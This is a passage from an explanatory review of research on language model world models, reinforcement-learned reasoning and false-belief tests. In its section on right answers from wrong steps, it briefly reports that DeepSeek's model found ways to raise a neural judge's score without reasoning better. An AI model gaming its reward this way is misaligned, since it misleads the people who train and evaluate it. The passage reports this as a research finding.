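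Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured how much probability the original network gives to illegal moves. The figure was low for most of the game but rose to 7.1% near the end. The 0.01% error rate is consistent with this because it counts only the network's top choice. A program that applied the rules exactly would give illegal moves no probability at any stage.

Cao and colleagues then gave the network games containing an illegal move. Linear probes could detect from its activations whether the move was on an occupied square, trapped no discs or would have been legal only for the other player. They also built a detector that needed no labelled examples, only the size of the change in activations from one move to the next. Given one legal and one illegal move, it scored the illegal one higher about 68% of the time, or 75% after they converted the activations into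 a sparser code. The network's activations therefore contain information about broken rules as well as disc positions. The researchers did not test whether changing those activations would make the network break a rule, so it is unknown whether the network uses this information.

### From a board game to text

Othello-GPT has a world model in the weak sense, because a simple probe can recover the board from its activations. It also meets part of the strong definition, since its representation of the board helps produce its output and the network can handle boards that no game reaches. It meets all three criteria for "automatically", since nothing in its architecture, objective or data describes a board. The interventions refute the claim that next-move training produces only correlations between moves, though critics can reasonably dispute how compact the network's method is.

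How consistently the network tracked the board depended on its training games. Cao and colleagues describe a study by Vafa and colleagues that compared a network trained on random games with one trained on championship games. The championship network could accept a next move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The network trained on random games had neither problem. Random play covers odd positions that good players avoid, but there were also far more random games, so the difference could be due to variety, quantity or both.

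Ordinary text resembles the championship games in this respect, because people write for a purpose and leave out most of what could happen. A news story also leaves most of its setting unstated, whereas sixty moves determine every square of an Othello board. No program can compute the correct state of the story's world to compare with a probe's answer. Li and colleagues suggested studying next language models whose training text includes game transcripts, and artificial stories generated from a known world.

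Mitchell wrote in 2025 that the evidence for abstract world models in large language models was still not strong, despite results from Othello, chess and mazes. A language model also has to distinguish many kinds of situation, often without being told which rules apply. Chawla and colleagues found that a small transformer can do this for two games mixed in equal proportions, but they did not test larger or uneven mixtures.

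## Maps and planetary orbits

Unlike an Othello network, whose world is 64 squares, a language model trains on text about the real world. Some facts about that world, such as where Lyon is or when a song came out, are easy to compare with the model's activations. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) took the idea of a world model literally and tried to extract a map from Meta's Llama-2 models.

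### Latitude, longitude and year

Gurnee and Tegmark collected the names of about 40,000 places around the world, 30,000 in the United States and 20,000 in New York City. They also made three lists with dates, covering the deaths of historical figures, the release of songs, films and books, and the publication of newspaper headlines. They ran each name through a base model, recorded the activations at its last token, and trained a linear probe to turn these into coordinates or a date:

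Ŷ = AW, where W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

Each row of A contains the activations for one name, Y contains the true coordinates or dates, and I is the identity matrix. λ sets a penalty on large weights, which keeps the probe from fitting noise.

They then tested the probes on new names. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the probe accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places worldwide, 86% within the United States, and only 36% within New York, where many of the buildings and bridges are obscure. For the three lists of dates, the figures ranged from 75% to 89%. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better, and larger models gave a better fit than smaller ones.

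A probe could predict locations well even if the model had no map and its activations recorded only which country a place is in. The probe could learn France's latitude from the French places in its training data and assign it to Lyon, in which case the geography would be in the probe and not in the model. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes without any places from one country and tested them on that country. To score the prediction for Lyon, they measured the share of places whose predicted position was closer to the real Lyon than Lyon's own predicted position was. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised the average error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes got the relative position of the missing countries roughly right, but not the absolute position. Leaving out a borough of New York raised the error to 0.43, while leaving out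 a century of historical figures made almost no difference. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a map, because the model could still be storing membership in regions that don't follow national borders.

They also acknowledge that a model may not use the information a probe can read from it. To test this, they found a single unit in the smallest Llama-2 model whose value correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They then gave the model prompts saying that a work by a certain artist "was written in 19". Fixing the unit at different values changed the predicted decade for all three works they tried. This is direct evidence that the model uses the information, but only for dates and only in three examples.

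Marcus, in *muddles about models*, accepted the results but not the conclusion, objecting that "correlations aren’t causal, semantic models". The experiment on dates weakens this objection, because changing the unit changed the output. But a map should also support inferences, such as which of two cities is closer to a third, and Gurnee and Tegmark only conjecture that the model uses its coordinates for this. They call the coordinates an ingredient of a world model. The case is also weak by the data criterion, because Llama-2's training text is full of dates and probably includes many coordinates.

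*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) describes a probe that searches for smooth functions of date or position that can be predicted linearly from the activations. Applied to two of Gurnee and Tegmark's lists, it can detect a timeline that curves through the activations, which a probe for the year alone would flatten into a straight line. Like the earlier probes, it does not test whether the model uses the representations it finds.

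### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A network trained only on routes allows a cleaner test, because researchers know the true street plan. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers from scratch on directions through Manhattan. They took the start and end points from taxi records but generated the routes themselves on a map with 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave the start, the destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one network on shortest routes, another on shortest routes calculated with randomly altered street lengths, and a third on random walks.

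The networks then had to find routes between new pairs of places. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. All three networks almost always chose a legal next turn. A linear probe could identify the current junction from their activations at least 91% of the time.

The researchers drew the map that the random-walk network implied by generating 6,400 routes and fitting streets to them. Their algorithm started from the true junctions and used real streets wherever it could. The map still contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. Occasional errors do not explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

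A network can have a map this bad and still make legal turns almost always. Perfect accuracy would guarantee the right map, because a route is legal exactly when every turn in it is legal, but near-perfect accuracy guarantees much less. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect Four in which players keep dropping discs until all seven columns are full. On a board with 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

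Their own test compares two routes to the same place. In the map below, all streets are two-way and a driver wants to get from A to D.

```
A ----- B
  \     |
    \   |
      \ |
        C ----- D
```

"East, south" and "southeast" both lead from A to C. After either route, the driver can continue east to D, north to B or northwest to A. A network with the right map should therefore accept the same continuations after both. If it accepts "north" after "east, south" but not after "southeast", it is inconsistent about whether a street leads from C to B. The test also covers continuations of several turns, and counts a continuation as accepted if the network gives every turn in it a probability above 1%.

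The researchers also tested whether networks distinguish routes that end in different places. The driver can go south from B, which she reaches by going "east", but not from C, which she reaches by going "southeast", so a network should accept "south" only after the first route. The random-walk network passed this test almost perfectly, but it treated two routes to the same place alike only half the time.

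They then forced the networks to take detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one that still left a route to the destination.

| Training routes | Same continuations after two routes to one place | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 1% of turns | At 10% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
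| Shortest, altered street lengths | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa said he was surprised by how quickly performance fell. But detours were also a new kind of problem for the networks trained on shortest routes, because their training included almost no examples of a driver recovering from a wrong turn. Even a network that imitated shortest routes perfectly would give legal but wasteful turns very little probability, so the 1% threshold would penalize it. Neither explanation applies to the random-walk network, whose map was inconsistent but good enough for most journeys even when three-quarters of the turns were forced.

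Vafa and colleagues found similar inconsistency in language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle they gave it about seating three people in three chairs. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it gave matching answers about which further clues were allowed only 21% of the time.

### Orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler described the path of each planet as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force:

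F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses do not cover, such as falling objects. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits makes the same advance, a problem similar to the discovery of a virtual world's physics, which a 2016 survey had asked AI researchers to forecast.

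They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of the planets. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. To find out what it had learned, they used a method called an inductive bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, it does not read the activations, but tests how the network generalises from a few examples of a new task. On the map with four junctions, it would work like this:

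1. Choose the world model to test for. Here, the state after any route is the junction the driver has reached.
2. Make many small training sets in which the answer depends only on the state. One set might label A and C with 1 and B and D with 0, and the next might use another random labelling.
3. Train a fresh copy of the network on each set.
4. Have every copy label routes that were not in its set, and compare the answers across copies.

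If the network generalises by junction, each copy should give "east, south" and "southeast" the same label, whatever that label is. Routes to different junctions should often get different labels. The two scores are

R = P(same label | same state)

D = 1 − P(same label | different states)

which the researchers rescale so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. For orbits, the state consists of masses, relative positions and velocities, which vary continuously. They therefore compared the network's answers with those of a reference model that received the true state.

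The network did badly on orbits. Its outputs were often similar for very different states and different for very similar ones. Vafa and colleagues also trained it to predict forces, using the true values at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system, and it predicted the forces at the other points poorly. In a larger experiment on simulated systems, they searched for the formula that best fitted its predicted forces. Five samples of systems produced five different formulas, one of which was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). Three of the five did not include distance. When a simple method that received the true state predicted the forces, the search found Newton's law every time.

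The strange formulas aren't good evidence of laws that the network follows, because a search like this returns some formula for any set of numbers. The larger experiment was also harder than it looks, because the force on a planet depends on its mass, which has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun. The network could therefore predict orbits without representing mass. The researchers compensated by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. In the experiment on our solar system, they rescaled the forces for each planet so that its mass cancelled out, and the network still failed. It also failed when they trained it on pairs of bodies with similar masses.

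Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to two simpler worlds, a lattice and Othello. In the lattice, an agent moves along a line of up to five positions. With five, the transformer scored 0.48 on R and 0.68 on D, while an LSTM, an older recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, training on games left the transformer's R score unchanged at about 0.70 and lowered its D score from 0.84 to 0.62.

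Part of the explanation is that different states can allow the same next moves. On the line, an agent can move either way from any position except the two ends. In Othello, two different boards can have the same legal moves, and the transformer distinguished such boards less well (0.46) than boards with different legal moves (0.63). It had learned from next-move training to distinguish boards mainly where the difference affected the next move.

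The Othello scores are compatible with the experiments in which editing the internal board changed the predicted moves. A network can use the board to find legal moves and still generalise from other information, such as the order of the moves, when it learns arbitrary labels from a hundred examples. Training on games did help with a more natural task, judging which colour had more discs. After further training on that task, the transformer was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that had never trained on games.

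### Three changes that brought out the forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the missing forces to the way Vafa and colleagues had set up the orbit task. That setup divided each axis into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. The vectors for the bins started out random, so the network had to learn from the data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear fit from these vectors to the true coordinates had an R² of only 0.86, and neighbouring positions were badly scrambled. A network needs accurate positions to compute distances, which it needs to compute forces.

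Liu and colleagues studied this problem in small transformers that predicted a point moving back and forth along a line. The error in the learned positions followed the formula

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33)

where D is the number of training tokens and V the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by about 2.5, and it takes more than twice as much data to undo that. Using fewer bins helps, but makes each position less precise.

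The alternative is to give the network coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues found that small errors built up as the network predicted one position after another, until planets fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct for errors. With the right amount of noise, numbers gave better predictions than bins for every amount of data they tried.

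The last change was to how far back the network could look. By Newton's laws, the current and previous positions are enough to predict the next one over a short interval Δt:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t) Δt² / |r(t)|³

Here r(t) is the planet's position relative to the sun and M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. When Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions, linear probes recovered the forces with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the forces but about 0.998 for the dimensions of the ellipse.

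The network with the longer history learned something closer to Kepler's model of elliptical orbits and predicted orbits more accurately. A curve through many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them, so training for accurate prediction favoured the ellipse.

Liu and colleagues simulated a single planet around a sun of fixed mass, so their network never had to learn how force depends on mass. Their evidence also comes from linear probes, which don't show whether the network uses the forces. Someone who did not already know the form of Newton's laws would have had no particular reason to choose a history of two positions. This counts against the result by the architecture criterion, though the hint is small. Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier success by Lemos and colleagues, who recovered the law of gravitation by building Newton's laws of motion into the network.

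### Training a network to predict its own next state

A standard transformer can look back at the whole route whenever it predicts a turn, so it does not have to keep an up-to-date summary of where the driver is. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, added a training objective that rewards such a summary. Alongside the usual prediction of the next token, a small second network receives the transformer's final activations h at one position and the token that comes next, and has to predict the activations at the next position:

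ĥₜ₊₁ = p(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

Training adjusts both networks to make this prediction accurate. If both objectives succeeded perfectly, hₜ would contain everything in the past that matters for predicting the future. One could read the next token's probabilities from hₜ, update hₜ with that token, and repeat to the end of the sequence. The second network is needed only during training.

Teoh and colleagues tested the method on the random-walk taxi routes. They trained for six passes through the data because performance was still improving after the single pass Vafa and colleagues had used.

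| Training objective | Same continuations after two routes to one place | Valid routes with detours at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|
| Next token, one pass (Vafa and colleagues) | 50% | 74% |
| Next token, six passes | 65% | 85% |
| Several future tokens, six passes | 64% | 95% |
| Next token and next internal state, six passes | 71% | 95% |

If the two studies are comparable, longer training improved consistency more than the new objective did. Networks trained to predict several future tokens handled detours as well as those trained to predict the internal state. The new objective did produce the most consistent network, and the map reconstructed from that network's routes had only scattered, mostly local errors, but the network still failed the test for 29% of pairs.

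### Architecture, objective or data?

Transformers can do much better on these tasks than the first results suggested, so the architecture does not rule out a good map. But it does contribute to the problem, because a transformer has unrestricted access to the past and can predict well without a consistent summary of the present. On the line of five positions, the transformer scored lower than the LSTM on both measures.

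The training data made the largest difference in the taxi experiments. But the more varied data were also more plentiful, as with the Othello games. The random-walk network trained on about 30 times as many routes as the shortest-route network and had about 17 times as many parameters.

Next-token prediction does not guarantee that a transformer learns the model a researcher has in mind, because it rewards anything that predicts the training sequences well. For orbits, that can be an ellipse, and for shortest routes, it can be a method that fails after one wrong turn. Changing the objective helps on small worlds with exact rules, but there is little evidence yet that it helps with ordinary text. Teoh and colleagues trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. The best version with their objective averaged 59.2% on standard multiple-choice tests, compared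 with 58.8% for plain next-token training.

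## Step-by-step reasoning learned from rewards

A transformer that answers a question immediately has to finish its reasoning within a fixed number of layers. If it first writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, it runs through its layers again for every token and can use the results of earlier steps.

In 2022 two groups showed how to get these steps from an ordinary language model. Wei and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt, while Kojima and colleagues just added the sentence "Let's think step by step". Both methods substantially raised accuracy on complex tasks without changing the model's parameters, so the models must have learned to write useful steps during earlier training. Developers then began to train models on worked solutions, many of them written by people. Writing these solutions takes a lot of human labour, and training on them may limit a model to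 methods people already use.

### Rewards for right answers alone

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, tested whether a model could do without the worked solutions. The Chinese company DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own markers. The model received one reward for a correct final answer and another for using the markers, but neither depended on the content of the reasoning. A program checked the answers to mathematics problems against known results and ran tests on computer code.

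For each question the model made 16 attempts. The training method, called GRPO, gave attempt i the value

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r stands for the rewards of all 16 attempts and std is their standard deviation. Suppose 4 attempts are correct and earn 1, the other 12 earn 0, and the reward for markers is the same for all. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt has a value of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore works only on questions that the model sometimes gets right.

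Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. Both final scores were well above the average for human competitors.

The answers also grew longer throughout training, although the reward did not favour length. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to spend more time on hard problems. But raising the limit on answer length also contributed. When they doubled it to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, both length and accuracy jumped.

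R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the later model DeepSeek-R1, the company first collected thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then alternated training on examples with RL. This improved the model's general usefulness much more than its mathematical ability. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on the same AIME problems, only two points above R1-Zero's score.

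### The "aha moment"

An intermediate version of R1-Zero was partway through solving an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its steps. Guo and colleagues report that the word "wait" suddenly became more common during training, and they take this as a sign that the model had developed a new way of reasoning without anyone teaching it.

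Their own appendix gives a reason for doubt, since the base model had trained on web pages and e-books with a great deal of mathematics and code, and so had already seen many examples of written reasoning. Some of the pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, cite three studies that trace such self-correction to base models. They also sampled a base model 2,048 times on the hardest AIME problems, and some of its correct answers were long and included checks of earlier steps.

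RL can still make a rare behavior common. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, and its use of "Wait" rose from 0.3 to 5.7 times per answer. But the word seems to matter little by itself. They found that inserting words like "Wait" into the base model's answers by fixed rules did not give the same benefit as the trained model's choices. They also cite a study in which suppressing such words shortened the answers without lowering accuracy. The "aha moment" is therefore weak evidence of a new ability.

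### Counting attempts

R1-Zero's higher score could mean that it solves problems the base model cannot, or that it reliably solves problems the base model solved only occasionally. To distinguish these, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In practice p is unknown, so researchers make n attempts, count the c correct ones and estimate

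pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. With one correct attempt out of four, for example, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct attempt, so pass@2 is 0.5.

Now suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After RL, it solves A in 95% of attempts but never solves B. The average scores are:

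| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 48% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, yet the base model can solve more problems.

When k is large, a model can get a high pass@k by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. A high pass@k on such problems is convincing only if someone also checks the reasoning.

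### Problems the base model could already solve

Yue and colleagues found the table's pattern in real models. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RL-trained versions on six sets of mathematics problems. The RL versions solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set, the largest base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its RL version when both had 128 attempts. They saw the same reversal in programming and in problems with images, where most of the starting models had already had some further training.

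They checked for lucky guesses by reading the answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had solved 25 such problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and for 24 of them at least one answer contained valid reasoning. It had solved 7 such problems on AIME. One was unclear, and 5 of the other 6 had a valid solution. Guessing therefore does not explain most of the base models' successes, though the AIME numbers are small.

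Yue and colleagues also measured the probability the base model assigned to the RL version's answers. These were among the answers the base model was most likely to write. The researchers conclude that RL makes good reasoning paths more likely but does not create new ones. This test covered only two AIME problems, and the pass@k comparisons are stronger evidence. In a separate experiment, accuracy on single attempts rose from 26.1% to 42.5% as training went on, while pass@256 fell.

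By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model however many attempts each was allowed. A small network can therefore learn to solve problems that its base model seldom or never solves. But this does not show how DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, acquired its own methods.

More recently, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, looked only at problems that RL had apparently fixed. They found 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RL and right afterwards, then sampled the original model 64 times on each.

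| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 29 problems solved | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The original model could solve all 29 problems. It had failed them under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, but with ordinary sampling it already solved them almost a quarter of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence about problems that a base model almost never solves.

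Du and colleagues also found that in another small model, RL had mainly strengthened activations linked to formatting, such as line breaks between steps. When they added the strengthened directions to the original model's activations, its score rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as after RL (17.5%). The score counted only correct answers in the expected format. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less, so most of the gain came from presenting answers in a form that the grading program could read. Longer training did improve the reasoning somewhat. After another 2,000 steps, accuracy regardless of format had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%.

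### What an opening word can do

If a base model can already reason, a small intervention might be enough to make it do so. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, fixed the first two tokens of every answer and let the base model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model, the tokens were a full stop with two line breaks, followed by "Okay". Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with RL. For the larger Qwen3-14B, starting answers with "Alright" and a comma raised accuracy from 72% to 87%.

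The researchers found these openings without using any correct answers. They took 20 openings that the base model was likely to write, tried each on 30 training problems, and kept the one that led to the most agreement between repeated attempts. RL makes the same openings more likely, and it raised the probability of Olmo's from 0.14 to 0.65. The extra length of the answers explains only part of the effect, because some other openings produced answers about twice as long but scored worse than no fixed opening.

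"Okay" works because of Olmo's training data. After the main training on ordinary text, a middle stage included synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning, 83% of which began with "Okay". Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout these examples and repeated the stage with a tenth of the usual data. When answers started with "Chicken", the resulting model's accuracy was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited text. In a similar experiment, they trained a model to respond to "Think duck duck goose" as it would to "Think step by step".

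These results make Olmo a weak example of reasoning learned automatically. Its architecture has no component for reasoning, and the RL reward does not specify the steps, but its training text contained many demonstrations of such steps. DeepSeek says it added no artificial examples to its base model's training text, so R1-Zero is a somewhat stronger example, though that text still included solutions written by people and some answers from other models.

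On harder problems, an opening word accounts for less of the gain. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems, where RL had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Starting the base model's answers with "Alright" raised its accuracy to 13.2%, about 35% of the gain from RL. They then generated answers with the base model but substituted the RL version's most probable next token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions made up only about 4% of the tokens but raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain.

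The base model can thus do most of the reasoning once something else makes a few decisions for it. Those decisions are not trivial, since accuracy reached only 14.7% when the researchers used the base model's own most probable token at the same kinds of position. A single choice can also redirect everything that follows, and the combined answers were almost twice as long as the base model's. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the RL version 61.4%, so RL had improved the model's choices but somewhat reduced their variety.

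### Solutions the starting model did not find

Nobody can list everything that a large language model has read, so it is hard to show that RL taught it something new. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a transformer from scratch on an artificial puzzle. The puzzle's rules replace a letter with a string of letters, and the transformer sees them applied in both directions. Suppose one rule turns "c" into "ae" and another turns "a" into "bc". To reduce "bae" to a single letter, the transformer can turn "ae" back into "c", which gives "bc", and then turn "bc" back into "a".

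After this training, the researchers used GRPO to reward the network for reducing long strings to the right letter. They limited each answer to 256 tokens and chose many strings that were too long to reduce one rule at a time. Going straight from "bae" to "a" would save a step, but the original training data contained no such shortcuts.

Before RL, the network solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. The researchers knew all the rules, so they could check each step it took. At first, the network became better at applying single rules. Later it combined several rules into one valid step, and these shortcuts became more common than single-rule steps after about 12,500 rounds of training. It reused many of the same shortcuts on new problems.

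Comparing correct attempts with wrong ones was important. The researchers also tried a simpler method that only imitates the network's successful attempts. With this method, the network improved faster at first, then stalled, because it copied everything in a successful attempt, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm. Suppose an invalid shortcut appears in 1 of 4 correct attempts and in 6 of 12 wrong ones. Imitation reinforces the shortcut, but GRPO, with the values from the earlier example, gives it 1 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, or about −1.7, so it becomes less likely.

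The starting network's training also mattered, because shortcuts emerged reliably only if it included several reductions in a row. A network trained on as many reductions overall, but fewer in a row, did much worse. RL therefore built on behavior the network had already learned from next-token training.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test on circuits of logical operations with Qwen3-4B, a model trained on ordinary text. They first taught it to remove one operation at a time, then used RL to reward correct final results. On four levels of problems too long to solve one operation at a time, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 with 16 attempts. Before RL, it had rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts. It also learned more than fixed strings of symbols, since on 7 of 9 circuits it correctly used a shortcut that neither its examples nor its RL problems had required, though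 this shortcut was similar to ones it had practised.

This is good evidence that RL can produce steps that a model almost never took before. But the problems were difficult because of the limit on length. The starting models knew the individual operations and might have solved the problems slowly under a higher limit. RL taught them to shorten a procedure, which is a smaller advance than discovering how to solve a kind of problem they had no method for.

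### Skills without a complete solution

The two sets of results are compatible if the effect of RL depends on what the model can do beforehand. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, suggests measuring before RL starts whether the model has the individual skills a solution needs, and whether it ever produces a complete solution in a realistic number of attempts. If both are true, as in the experiments by Yue and by Du, RL mostly makes the model reach such solutions more reliably. If the model has the skills but hardly ever combines them, RL may teach it to do so, as in the letter puzzle. If it lacks some of the skills, it probably needs other training first.

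RL does not always teach a model to combine skills it already has. In experiments with three small language models, Qu found that some could reliably carry out every individual operation but did not improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. GRPO has nothing to reinforce when every attempt in a group fails. After these models were given a moderate number of worked examples of the combination, RL improved them substantially. The letter puzzle included easier problems on which the network could already earn rewards, which probably helped it reach the harder ones.

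There is therefore no single answer to whether RL creates reasoning or brings out reasoning the base model already had. For school mathematics and much of competition mathematics, the evidence favours the second view, at least for models of this size. None of these comparisons tested R1-Zero, and the largest model Yue and colleagues tested had less than a twentieth as many parameters. They also leave open whether much longer training, or training in which a model acts over many turns, would extend a model's abilities further beyond those of its base model.

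### Right answers from wrong steps

A model can earn a reward for its final answer even if its reasoning is bad. In the letter puzzle, an attempt with invalid steps could earn the full reward if it had the right format and ended in the right letter, though GRPO kept such steps rare. Yue and colleagues read an RL version's correct answers to the six hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found valid reasoning for only four. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) cites research that found many inconsistencies and factual errors in chains of thought. It also describes rewards for individual steps, which give more guidance during training. Guo and colleagues had avoided using neural networks as judges because their model tended to find ways to raise the judge's score without reasoning better.

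A model's reasoning steps can be valid even if it doesn't use them, since it could settle on an answer early and then write a correct argument for it. Finding the right content in the text therefore doesn't show that the answer depends on it, just as finding information with a probe doesn't show that the model uses that information. Testing for dependence requires changing the text and checking whether the answer changes.

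The experiments with opening words did this in a limited way. Two fixed tokens raised Olmo's accuracy by 36 percentage points, so the written text clearly affects what the model does next. When Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at later points in Olmo's answers, it helped in the first or second paragraph but lowered accuracy in the third to sixth. But "Okay" contains no mathematics, so its effect does not show that a model's answer follows from the calculations it has written. A more direct test would change a number midway through a solution and check whether the final answer changed accordingly.

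## False-belief tests given to language models

The story of Maxi, who goes out before someone moves his chocolate, comes from a test that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983 to find out when children understand that beliefs can be wrong. The test only works if Maxi's belief is false. If he had watched the move, a child could answer correctly by naming the cupboard that contains the chocolate, without thinking about Maxi. Children under about four and a half typically name that cupboard even when Maxi was away.

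Psychologists call this an unexpected transfer task. In the related unexpected contents task, a child opens a crayon box, finds sweets inside, and has to say what another child who has not looked will think is in the box.

### What researchers expected

Before 2022, researchers who wanted a machine to track beliefs usually built or trained it for that purpose. In 2018 Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind presented ToMnet, a network with one component for an agent's general character and another for its current mental state. They trained it to predict the moves of simulated agents in small grid worlds, and it learned to predict the behaviour of agents with false beliefs. Its designers had decided in advance that it would model other agents and which components would do so.

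In 2022 Maarten Sap and colleagues tested GPT-3 on questions about false beliefs. According to the summary in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, it answered at most 60% correctly, compared with 90–100% for people. It scored 55% on questions about everyday social situations, compared with over 85% for people. Sap and colleagues doubted that larger models alone would close the gap, and suggested that methods centred on people and their social situations might work better.

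Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, argued that because text is full of people with differing beliefs, a model trained to predict it might acquire something like theory of mind as a by-product. He published this hypothesis together with his results, so it doesn't count as a forecast.

### Forty tasks with eight versions each

Kosinski used 20 unexpected contents tasks and 20 unexpected transfer tasks. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote original stories for them in August 2021, so that the stories were unlikely to be in the models' training data.

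In one story, a bag contains popcorn but is labeled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before, and she reads the label without opening it. The model then fills in the missing word in two sentences, in separate runs. In one, Sam opens the bag and sees that it is full of something, which tests whether the model has followed the story. In the other, she calls a friend to say that she has found a bag full of something, which tests what the model predicts she believes.

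Three control versions remove the reason for Sam's mistake. The table shows how often GPT-4 gave the right word for Sam's belief when Kosinski sampled 1,000 completions.

| Version of the story | Right word for Sam's belief | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sam reads the wrong label | chocolate | 100% |
| Sam looks inside, then reads the label | popcorn | 88.5% |
| The label is correct | popcorn | 99.7% |
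| A cousin tells Sam about the popcorn, and she believes it | popcorn | 99.6% |
| Reversed: chocolate in the bag, "popcorn" on the label | popcorn | 100% |

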